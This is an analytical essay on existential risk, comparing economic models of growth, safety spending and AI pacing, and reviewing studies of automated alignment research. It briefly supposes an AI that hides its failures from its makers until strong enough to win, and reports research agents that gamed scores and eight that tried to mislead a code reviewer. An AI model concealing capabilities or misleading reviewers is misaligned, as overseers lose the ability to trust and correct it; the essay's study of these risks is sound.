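If there are nine survivable crises for every unsurvivable one, the chance of surviving the first crisis is 90%. A world that will act only after a crisis therefore accepts a 10% risk of never getting to act. If governments need three crises before they act, the chance of surviving all three is 0.9³, or about 73%. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot", which implies that they have already failed to act on some.

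The ratio of nine to one is only an illustration, and the true ratio probably differs between dangers. Disease outbreaks vary widely in size, so a moderate one is likely to precede the worst. A loss of control over AI might also begin with small failures, and some of the 2026 incidents look like such failures. But a system that could plan around its makers would have reason not to alarm them until it was strong enough to win, so small failures by weaker systems may be a poor guide to how a stronger one would fail.

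A survivable crisis can also make governments less restrained. The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. After an AI disaster, a government might conclude that it must take control of the most powerful systems before a rival does.

### What survival can show

Humanity has had the power to do itself enormous harm since 1945 and has survived. This is weaker evidence of skill in managing that danger than it seems, because of a selection effect. Observers exist only in histories without extinction, so anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, however large the danger was.

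Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Compare two explanations of the past eighty years, skill and luck:

odds of skill, after the evidence = odds before × P(survival | skill) / P(survival | luck)

Suppose the chance of extinction over the period was 5% if people managed the danger skilfully and 50% if they did not. Someone who starts with even odds and ignores the selection effect multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9, and ends up 66% confident that people managed the danger skilfully. But anyone alive to ask the question would observe survival under either explanation. On that reasoning, the probability of observing survival is 1 in both cases, and the odds stay even.

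Philosophers disagree about whether to take the correction this far. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but he can still reasonably suspect that they missed on purpose. By analogy, survival would be some evidence. In the example above, though, the dispute is only about whether to multiply the odds by 1 or by 1.9, and neither number justifies much confidence.

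*A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, an online essay, quotes the astronomer Milan Ćirković's stronger claim that it is a fallacy to dismiss existential disasters because none has happened in the last thousand or even million years. His claim goes too far for natural disasters, as the estimates by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show, but it is much more convincing for human-made risks, which have a far shorter record.

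The effect applies fully only to extinction. A nuclear war would probably leave many survivors who could look back on it and draw conclusions. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore better evidence than the absence of extinction, though either skill or luck could still explain it.

Near misses can help to separate the two explanations, because people survive to count them. If there were *n* near misses in *T* years and each had a probability *q* of turning into war, then

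yearly risk of war ≈ n × q / T

If there were ten near misses in eighty years and each had a 10% chance of ending in war, the yearly risk was about 1.25%, and the chance of getting through all ten without war was 35%. If each had a 1% chance, the yearly risk was about 0.125% and the chance of getting through was 90%. Historians can estimate the number of near misses from archives, although some are surely still secret. The chance that each would have ended in war is harder to estimate, because people can disagree about whether an incident was a narrow escape or a safeguard working.

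The details of an incident can narrow this disagreement. In November 1979 American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing, and stood down. A similar error would probably face the same independent checks again. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, used his own judgement and reported the warning as false. Much depended on who was on duty, which suggests a higher *q*. Many incidents of this second type would be a reason to attribute survival largely to luck.

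### Whether warnings breed fatalism

People may ignore warnings, but the psychologist Steven Pinker worries in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that they may instead believe them and give up. "If humanity is screwed, why sacrifice anything to reduce potential risks?" he asks. He complains that few writers on technological risk consider the psychological effect of constant talk of doom.

Pinker supports this with a 2013 survey. He reports that among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the future looks grim and so "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". Randle and Eckersley (2015) published the survey in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*. Of the 2,073 people they questioned in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, 54% put the chance that our way of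 life will end within 100 years at 50% or more.

Pinker quotes the result correctly but leaves out two comparisons. The majority was 52% of the worried respondents, and 42% of the less worried agreed with the same statement. Even so, 79% of the worried group in Randle and Eckersley's survey agreed that "we need to transform our worldview and way of life" to create a better future, compared with 77% of the others.

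The figures on extinction, which Pinker does not mention, support his argument better. Of those who put the chance of human extinction within a century at 50% or more, 60% agreed with the statement about looking after ourselves, compared with 44% of the rest. But support for transforming our way of life was almost the same in both groups, at 77% and 78%. The statement is also a poor measure of fatalism because it includes the claim that the future looks grim, so pessimists are more likely to agree with it whatever they intend to do. And a single survey cannot show whether fear makes people withdraw or withdrawn people are more fearful.

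In a point-by-point reply to Pinker's chapter, his online critic says that researchers on existential risk have thought about morale, and cites Bostrom's remark that the purpose is to improve our chances, not to wallow in gloom. Pinker also cites the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, who suggests that fear of collapse is a major reason why Americans are not happier as their lives improve. The critic finds no data behind this claim and suggests that worry about the end of the world may move people to act, as it did the critic, though one person's experience shows little about how most people respond.

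They also disagree about the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail in 2000 because old programs stored only the last two digits of the year. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing happened. Pinker considers it a false alarm because many countries and small businesses that had not prepared had no trouble either. The critique cites a *New York Times* report that found much exaggeration but also legitimate concerns, and credited the repairs with helping financial markets reopen quickly after the September 2001 attacks. Pinker's comparison is good evidence that much of the spending was unnecessary, but it is not conclusive, because those who did not prepare may have used software that others had already fixed.

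Later research suggests that the effect of fear depends on what people believe about the cause. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a study by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues. Participants who thought the end of the world was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action against global threats. Those who thought divine forces control the end were less likely to support preventive measures. This is also a correlation, and people can support action in a survey without taking any. But the study suggests that people who expect a catastrophe become passive mainly when they think nobody can prevent it.

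## Whether richer societies buy enough safety

Preventing a catastrophe costs money, and so far people have spent little on it. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, little more than a millionth of what people consume in a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure leaves out most of the effort, such as the cost of regulation and of safety measures that also serve other purposes. They also give a reason to expect much more spending in future, which is that safety is a luxury good, meaning that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they grow richer.

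For a family that can barely afford fuel, a dangerous stove may be better than none. As the family's income rises, an extra dollar of fuel matters less and its members have more to lose by dying, so they have more reason to choose a safer stove. If whole societies behave this way, existential risk might rise while they are poor enough to accept new dangers and fall once they are rich enough to refuse them. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for inequality. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, discusses two earlier economic models in which risk turns from rising to falling, and calls this turn a "pivot to safety".

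### A planner who can buy safety

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, technology A grows at a constant rate g. A single planner decides for the whole world what share x of possible consumption people keep. They give up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. Consumption C and the hazard rate δ are then

C = A × x

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

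where δ̄ is a constant that sets the scale. A 1% advance in technology raises the hazard by about α% if x stays the same, and a 1% cut in x lowers it by about β%.

Survival requires β to be larger than α. To see why, imagine that people stop raising their living standards and put all further growth into safety. Substituting x = C/A gives

δ = δ̄ × C^β × A^(α − β)

With C fixed, the hazard falls as technology advances only if β exceeds α. Otherwise, new technology creates danger at least as fast as all the new wealth can remove it, and the planner could avert catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero. The model therefore assumes that the world can afford safety, but leaves open whether the planner will choose to buy enough of it.

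Whether richer societies buy enough safety depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At consumption C, one more dollar is worth C^(−γ), so if γ is 1.5, doubling a person's consumption reduces the value of the next dollar by about 65%. If γ is above 1, there is also a limit to how good consumption can make a life.

The planner keeps giving up consumption until a further 1% sacrifice would cost as much as it saves. The cost is proportional to C^(1 − γ). The benefit is the resulting fall in the hazard, β × δ, multiplied by v, the value of the future that people stand to lose. (The planner discounts this future for time and risk.) Setting cost equal to benefit and solving for the hazard gives

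δ = C^(1 − γ) / (β × v)

While people are poor, giving up even the first 1% of consumption for safety does more harm than good, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises at α times the growth rate. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts spending on safety and the equation applies.

Survival over all time is possible only if γ exceeds 1. In that case, growing consumption pushes the numerator towards zero while v approaches a ceiling, so the hazard falls exponentially and cumulative risk stays finite. If γ is exactly 1, the numerator stays constant and v grows in proportion to time, so the hazard eventually falls in inverse proportion to time. As the first section showed, catastrophe is eventually certain on such a path. If γ is below 1, v grows as fast as the numerator, so the hazard settles at a constant level above zero and catastrophe is again certain.

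Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. Economists infer such values from how people save, work and take risks at today's incomes. Applying them to societies many times richer is a reasonable guess.

### What the numbers imply

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with growth of 2% a year, a discount rate of 2%, α = 1 and β = 2. They suggest reading the first year as 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, which makes the 75th year the present. In this simulation, the hazard is now about 0.1% a year, rises for another 25 years to about 0.18%, and then falls. The chance of surviving forever from today is about 65%. They chose the parameters partly to put the turning point near that date and make the graph clear, so the date is not a forecast.

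In the long run the hazard declines at the rate

g × (β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1) = 2% × 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.4% a year

which halves it about every 173 years. After the peak, the yearly risk takes roughly a century just to return to today's level. Less than a tenth of the cumulative risk comes before the peak, and most of the rest is spread over several centuries of slow improvement.

Two centuries after the turning point, people in the simulation are also giving up more than 90% of what they could consume, although they still consume about seven times as much as today. No society has kept up a sacrifice on that scale for generations. But the size of the sacrifice depends on how safety works. In another version of the model, independent safeguards back one another up, so small increases in spending reduce the hazard more. With the same growth and γ, the hazard eventually falls by 1% a year, and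 people give up consumption more gradually.

Faster growth makes the simulated world safer in two ways. People spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and the prospect of a richer future gives the planner more reason to protect it now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the first effect with a sudden jump that puts technology ten years ahead, after which it grows as before. The world then skips a decade of exposure:

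risk avoided = ∫₀¹⁰ 0.001 × e^(0.02t) dt ≈ 0.011

new chance of survival ≈ 65% × e^0.011 ≈ 65.7%

A gain of 0.7 percentage points is small for a decade of progress. Cutting the hazard by a tenth in every year would add almost 3 points. A one-off 1.1% chance of catastrophe from the jump itself would cancel the gain.

Caring more about the future lowers the hazard more than getting richer does, at least with these parameters. Late in the decline, doubling the level of technology lowers the hazard at every later date by about 13%, while halving the planner's discount rate lowers it by about 43%. In this model, wealth can have the larger effect only if γ is above 2.

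Stopping growth altogether is the worst choice in the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger may have been much lower then, but people would face the nuclear standoffs and other hazards of the past century again, and if the century were repeated enough times, one of those hazards would presumably end in catastrophe. Growth that keeps slowing may not be enough either. With the parameters above, technology must eventually grow faster than the fifth power of time for survival to be possible.

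### When speed itself is dangerous

So far the danger has come from having a technology, which makes it a state risk. To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard by the speed of progress, Ȧ, to the power ζ:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

If policy stays fixed, doubling the speed of technological progress multiplies the yearly danger by 2^ζ, but the world takes half as many years to cover the same stretch of technology. The total danger over that stretch is therefore multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1).

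At ζ = 1 this factor is 1, and speed makes no difference to the total danger. Each new technology is then like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a comparison the economist Charles Jones used in a 2016 model. Pulling the trigger twice in one year is as dangerous as pulling it once in each of two years. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total danger. A value above 1 would make sense if people learned from each experiment how to run the next one safely, but had no time to learn when they hurried.

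Under the planner's policy, faster progress also leads to larger sacrifices for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once these sacrifices have begun, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). This threshold is 5 for the simulation's values of β and γ.

This more generous threshold relies on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, unlike protective equipment, which every laboratory needs for itself. It also applies only after the planner has started to spend on safety. In the simulation this is still 25 years away, and until then the threshold is 1.

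The December 2025 version of the paper puts the conclusion differently. A year earlier, Trammell and Aschenbrenner had written that acceleration typically increases risk only if policy fails badly or speed adds danger of its own. They now focus on the growth rate that minimises risk, which they describe as "typically positive" and possibly high. Faster development makes people both richer and safer until it reaches that rate, after which further growth adds risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, quotes their explanation that if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, growth can be too fast, but the safest rate remains above zero as long as there is any state risk.

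A small example shows how the two dangers pull against each other. Let s be the speed of progress relative to today's. At today's speed, a certain stretch of technology carries a state risk of a and a transition risk of b. With ζ = 2,

total risk = a/s + b × s

which is lowest when s = √(a/b). If a and b are both 2%, today's speed is the safest. If the transition risk is 8% instead, progress should be half as fast, which reduces the total from 10% to 8%. If the state risk is 8% and the transition risk 2%, it should be twice as fast.

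In the newer version, the case for speed therefore depends on the relative size of the two dangers, which nobody has measured. Writers who think AI is mainly a transition risk can accept the whole analysis and still want AI to develop more slowly.

### How much danger growth is worth

Going faster than the safest speed means deciding how much extra danger growth is worth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) examines that choice for AI. According to the newsletter article *AI acceleration*, Jones found that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about advancing AI for economic benefits alone, and that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction.

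A simplified gamble, not Jones's own model, shows why. AI either kills everyone, with probability p, or makes everyone m times richer for good. If utility is zero for the dead, people should accept only if

(1 − p) × u(mC) ≥ u(C)

where u is the utility of consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set up their simulation so that a year of life is now worth four times a year's consumption. With the same assumption, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is:

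| Reward | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as rich | 15% | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| Ten times as rich | 37% | 25% | 18% | 11% |
| Infinitely rich | Anything below 100% | 33% | 20% | 11% |

At γ = 3, people who would already be ten times richer gain almost nothing from infinite wealth, so they would not take any noticeable extra risk for it. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find a similar pattern when the risk of extinction grows with consumption up to some limit. If the curvature of utility is above 1, a planner tolerates very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth. At or below 1, the planner tolerates much more risk, and the amount depends more on how much growth AI brings.

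The percentages in the table are high because the calculation includes only the people who take the gamble. Anyone who also values future generations should accept much lower percentages.

A γ above 1 makes rich societies willing to pay for safety and unwilling to risk lives for more wealth. Someone who wants to accelerate AI therefore cannot consistently assume a high γ to argue that growth will eventually make the world safe and a low γ to justify the danger in the meantime.

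Jones found one important exception. People might reasonably accept more risk if AI lengthened their lives, because extra years do not lose value as quickly as extra dollars do. If AI would double a person's remaining years, and that person cared only about the expected number of years left, they would break even at a 50% risk of death whatever the value of γ. However, this reasoning again leaves out people not yet born.

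Trammell and Aschenbrenner disagree with this approach mainly about how safe it would be to stop developing technology. In their newest abstract, they criticise the literature for assuming that stopping would be perfectly safe. If stopping is dangerous too, people should compare the risk of AI with the risk of going without it. AI might, for example, help the world stop pandemics. But this changes the answer only to the extent that AI would reduce those other risks.

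### Whether money can buy safety

Aschenbrenner first presented the argument alone, in the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019). Thorstad, who doubts the time of perils hypothesis, discussed a 2020 version. According to an online *Summary* of his paper, he considered it the best argument for the hypothesis, but objected that it made existential risk depend on consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technological growth. Without the link to consumption, the model gave no strong reason to expect the risk to fall.

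This disagreement affects how much it is worth to reduce risk now. Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that if existential risk stays at a constant r per century, humanity can expect only (1 − r)/r further centuries, which is four if r is 20%. Halving the risk in this century alone would then add half a century to that expectation, whether r is 20% or 2%. This is a large benefit, but far smaller than the astronomical one often claimed for preventing extinction, which requires risk to fall sharply later on.

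Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe the current model withstands Thorstad's criticism. In that model, more advanced technology raises the hazard directly, even if people keep consuming the same share of what they could. This answers the objection as Thorstad stated it, but a related one remains, because the model still requires β to exceed α, which guarantees that the planner can reduce the danger by giving up enough consumption.

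The guarantee is plausible for nuclear weapons, because knowing how to build a bomb harms nobody until a government pays for the plants to make one, and governments can decide not to. It is less plausible for a pathogen that a few people could make cheaply, because the rest of the world could live frugally and still be in danger. Nobody knows whether the guarantee holds for AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

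Some evidence suggests that the first safety measures are cheap. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe over the next decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. That is about 0.06% of the world's consumption for a reduction of more than 5% in the risk, which implies a β of at least 87 for these first measures, compared with the 2 assumed in the simulation. Even if the estimate is far too optimistic, it suggests that people could buy a good deal of safety now.

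But a planner facing such prices would already be spending the money, and governments are not. Shulman and Thornley argue that existing policy is far from optimal even by conventional cost-benefit standards, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. The evidence that safety is affordable is therefore also evidence that real governments do not behave like the planner.

### One planner and many governments

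One reason is that a single government, unlike the planner, gets only part of the benefit of its sacrifices. Suppose ten equal countries each choose their own sacrifice and count only the benefit to their own citizens. A country that gives up 1% of its consumption lowers world consumption by only 0.1%, so its citizens give up 1% for a tenth of the protection they would get if all ten countries did the same.

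In a rough calculation with the simulation's parameters, the ten countries start paying for safety about 80 years later than the single planner would. The hazard peaks near 0.9% a year instead of 0.18%, and the chance of survival falls from 65% to roughly 10%. Faster growth would still help these countries by getting them through the dangerous period sooner. Cooperation would help them far more, but being richer does not by itself make them cooperate.

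Another problem is that some kinds of protection may improve on their own schedule, however rich people are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this makes acceleration disastrous. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k and raises the danger, while policies and safety tools that do not depend on it reduce the danger by a factor of (1 + t)^2. The hazard is then proportional to

(1 + t)^k / (1 + t)^2 = (1 + t)^(k − 2)

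If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and t counts centuries, slow progress with k = 0.5 gives a cumulative risk of 0.2 and an 82% chance of surviving forever. Faster progress with k = 1.5 makes the cumulative risk infinite and catastrophe certain, even though the yearly risk falls forever.

Some real safeguards seem to need time as well as money. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 25 years, and governments twice as rich might not have been much quicker. Scientists can run more experiments with a larger budget, but some have to follow others, and people come to trust a safety method partly because it has worked for years.

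This matters most for AI because it is developing so fast. In the simulation, growing wealth reduces the danger over centuries. If AI made technology grow ten times as fast, that decline would take decades in the model, and total state risk would fall at least tenfold. But this result depends on the planner adjusting policy at once and each safety measure working as soon as it is funded. For it to hold in practice, legislatures and laboratories would have to speed up about as much as technology did.

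Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could make slower development safer. They also deny that their work supports leaving dangerous technologies unregulated. In their model, growth reduces risk largely because it leads to strict regulation sooner.

### Which technologies should come first

The favourable results about acceleration apply when every technology arrives sooner in the same proportion. Governments and research funders rarely face that choice. They more often make narrower decisions, such as whether to fund a vaccine or restrict a type of experiment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that help people engineer pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

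This is an example of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones, so that protection arrives first. Bostrom recommends it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He points out that it can work even if every possible technology will eventually be invented, because the order still matters. Where protection cannot come first, it helps to shorten the gap between the danger and the protection.

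If a dangerous technology arrived in 10 years and protection against it in 30, with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year in between, the total risk would be about 10%. If all research went twice as fast, the technologies would arrive in 5 and 15 years, and the shorter gap would reduce the risk to about 5%. Bringing only the protection forward by ten years would have the same effect, but bringing only the dangerous technology forward by ten years would raise the risk to about 14%. Faster progress could therefore halve the risk or increase it by almost half, depending on which technologies it speeds up.

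Differential development is also difficult because it requires some foresight. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball stands for a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it. If all the balls felt the same, nobody could choose to leave the black ones until later, so people need some clue to what a line of research will produce. They often have one, as biologists do with research on making viruses more contagious, but scientists had very little warning of the nuclear chain reaction.

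Delaying a dangerous project by refusing to support it also requires enough funders and governments to agree. If one refuses and another steps in, the refusal delays the project only a little. Paying for protection is easier because a single funder can do it without anyone else's consent.

Many technologies are also hard to sort into dangerous and protective. Researchers who develop a vaccine may have to grow the virus it protects against. A method that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably can prevent accidents, but it also makes them more useful to customers, which attracts money for building stronger ones.

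AI companies are advancing one technology very quickly, while treaties and many physical defences develop at their usual pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner exclude such cases from their result, noting that developing risky technologies sooner need not lower the total risk if protective technologies don't also arrive sooner. AI can also speed up protective research, including research on its own safety. Whether faster AI development shortens or lengthens the dangerous period before protections catch up therefore depends on how much of the new capability goes into protection and how quickly that work produces results.

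## How much time AI safety work needs

Some kinds of protection take time as well as money, and there may not be much time in the case of AI. Many people who work on AI therefore favour pacing, which means slowing the most advanced development so that safety work and oversight can catch up. Amodei hopes this could provide an extra year or two. Whether that would be enough depends on what counts as safety research keeping pace with capability.

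Gan, an economist, makes the idea precise by separating the danger a model would pose without any safety research from the protection that research provides:

hazard rate = unprotected hazard × e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge, measured so that adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves the hazard. Safety research keeps pace if it halves the hazard at least as often as new capabilities double it.

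In Gan's main scenario, safety research falls far behind the growing hazard. During 18 months of development at full speed, the hazard would double about ten times without safety research, which halves it only a little more than twice. The actual hazard therefore rises about 250-fold, from 0.5% a month to a rate that would give a 70% chance of catastrophe within one month.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

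The scenario follows a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control.

Gan considers a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research to build stronger models, and safety research. At full speed, these get 45%, 50% and 5%. Total computing power doubles every six months, and stronger models speed up the research that produces their successors, so half of the capability gain and three quarters of the danger come in the last three months. Gan divides the danger equally between state risk, from operating the current model, and transition risk, from training a stronger one.

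A regulator then commits to two limits. The hazard may not exceed 4.92% a month for three leading companies combined, or about 1.6% each, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12-month limit reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped.

Gan starts with the last and most dangerous model to see whether the regulator can keep both promises. Without protection, that model's state risk alone would be 2.82 a month, which can exceed 1 because it is a rate.

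reduction needed = 2.82 / 0.0492 ≈ 57

halvings needed = log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8

time needed ≈ 5.8 × 2.9 months ≈ 17 months

The figure of 2.9 months per halving applies if the company puts all its computing power into safety research. That is twenty times the usual share, but Gan assumes it would make the research only 2.7 times as fast. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, because it comes from sources such as studying the models the company's customers already use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power.

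The regulator has 30 months, made up of the 18 that development takes at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. The 17.2 months of safety work needed fit into that period if research is as productive as Gan assumes. If productivity is below 17.2 / 30, or about 0.57, of the assumed level, no policy can complete the safety work within the permitted delay. The real threshold is higher, because a company that devoted all its resources to safety would never build the final model.

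Gan then describes a policy that works. For the first 12 months the company does only safety research and builds nothing stronger. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the full-speed path a year late with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the other seven eighths on safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results do not settle whether any policy could keep both.

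At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The full-speed risk would be even higher if research were less productive. Under the policy, customers get no AI services for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13% of the value they would have received over five years, because most of that value comes late, when computing power is far more plentiful.

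The table compares this policy with cheaper ones. Productivity is relative to the value Gan assumes, which counts as 1.

| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Risk if productivity is 1 | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None | None |
| Safety only for 12 months, then 87.5% on safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
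| Safety only for 12 months, then 5% on safety | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |
| Safety only for 7.5 months, then 40% on safety | 1 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |

A regulator who is more certain that safety research works can therefore choose a much less burdensome policy. But if the research is less productive than the regulator expected, companies face longer delays. A company that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling falls 12 months behind when the productivity of safety research is 1, 25 months behind when it is one half, and 52 months behind when it is one quarter.

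The ceiling alone also gives little protection. A hazard of 4.92% a month for 30 months results in a 77% chance of catastrophe. The policies in the table do much better because they keep the hazard well below the ceiling for most of the period.

### Where the numbers come from

The risk figures are all estimates rather than measurements. The AI Futures Project gave the 18 months and the 75% "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI will develop and how difficult alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) will be. It also guessed that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors judged each company's risk and the government capped it.

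Gan used that guess to calculate safety productivity, treating the assessors' regime as a 12-month pause at the beginning. For such a pause to reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, each month of research at the usual 5% share must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this figure, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so directly. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in a test, but they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate how much the risk has fallen.

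Different guesses lead to very different conclusions. If the same pause would reduce the risk only to 60%, a rough recalculation with Gan's formulas gives less than half the original productivity. With the same ceiling, the necessary safety work would take about 32 months even if it used all the computing power, so no policy could meet the deadline. But someone who puts the full-speed risk at 10% and keeps Gan's productivity and ceiling would need only about two halvings, or six months.

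The result also depends on whether early safety research still protects later models. A company that does its safety research first and builds afterwards relies on methods it developed for much weaker systems. If half of that knowledge stops being useful by the end, even the policy with the most safety research needs a productivity above 1 to keep both promises. This is a serious worry because stronger systems may fail in ways weaker ones cannot.

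A regulator would also have trouble enforcing the risk ceiling. The AI Futures Project wants third parties with employee-level access to estimate each company's monthly risk, but it acknowledges that a recent outside assessment by METR gave no numerical estimate. Limits on computing power are easier to check. They fix when capabilities arrive, but the risk still depends on how productive safety research turns out to be.

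### Whether AI can speed up safety research

AI might make safety research more productive. If it tripled that productivity, the 17 months in Gan's scenario would shrink to less than six. But AI also speeds up capability research, which Gan already assumes will be ten times as fast by the end of the scenario with the same computing power. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether its models could help alignment researchers as much as they help people who build stronger models.

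The most direct evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study also from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer. The researchers gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to correct, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. If an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. Agents could see each other's results and build on them.

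Chen and colleagues tried to prevent score gains that did not reflect real improvement. The agents could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The score combined three to five tests and was zero if any one of them showed no improvement. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one safety test secret from the agents.

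Models trained with the agents' top-scoring methods beat the untrained models on that hidden test for all ten faults. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect score for deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

Those figures make the comparison with people look stronger than it is. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea, but they could not test it and try again. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They present the study as evidence that agents, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person, can supply many promising methods for people to refine.

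In an early test on a much larger system, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that a weaker AI can help correct a stronger one. But the unfinished version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten faults that Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to correct.

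These results are hard to translate into Gan's terms. A method that closes 85% of the gap on a deception test does not necessarily remove 85% of the danger from deception, let alone 85% of the total hazard. Suppose that tests covered the causes of 90% of the hazard and that automated researchers eliminated all of them. The hazard would fall by a factor of ten, or 3.3 halvings, but the scenario requires 5.8 halvings, a factor of 57. To reach that, the tests would have to cover the causes of more than 98% of the hazard.

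Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct a fault that nobody can test for. They did not check whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability as the problems get harder, because feedback on capability is easier to obtain. Each agent in the main study made about 30 attempts in two days. If a fault appeared only when the model worked independently for a week, 30 attempts in sequence would take about seven months. More computers could run separate attempts in parallel, but they would not shorten a series in which each attempt builds on the last.

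The researchers confirmed that agents had also cheated on 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the 39 methods became a reported result. However, Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

A more basic objection applies even to honest agents. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes important tasks with no clear test of success. On these tasks, automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then release a dangerous system because it believed it had solved the alignment problem. This would be worse than an obvious failure, which would give the company a reason to stop.

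A small chance of such an error could account for much of the remaining risk, as with the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider. If a safety programme would cut the risk from 75% to 8%, but has a 10% chance of being worthless without anyone noticing, the total risk is about 15%. Checking the research better could then do as much good as producing more of it. The August study's evidence for automation is strongest where people already know what to measure, which is also where undetected errors are least likely.

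### More computing power instead of more time

A company could try to avoid delay by devoting more computing power to safety while still developing capabilities at full speed. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan asks what this would achieve and whether the extra computing power should come from customers or from capability research.

In the main case, the company takes computing power from customers and uses most of it early, because knowledge gained early protects more of what follows. No capability arrives late, but customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about 0.4% of five years' services. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts with a lower estimate.

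That is a large benefit for a small sacrifice, but it leaves far more danger than a year of safety research before further development would, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Doubling the share of computing power for safety from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If Gan's assumption about these returns is roughly right, computing power can replace only a little of the missing time.

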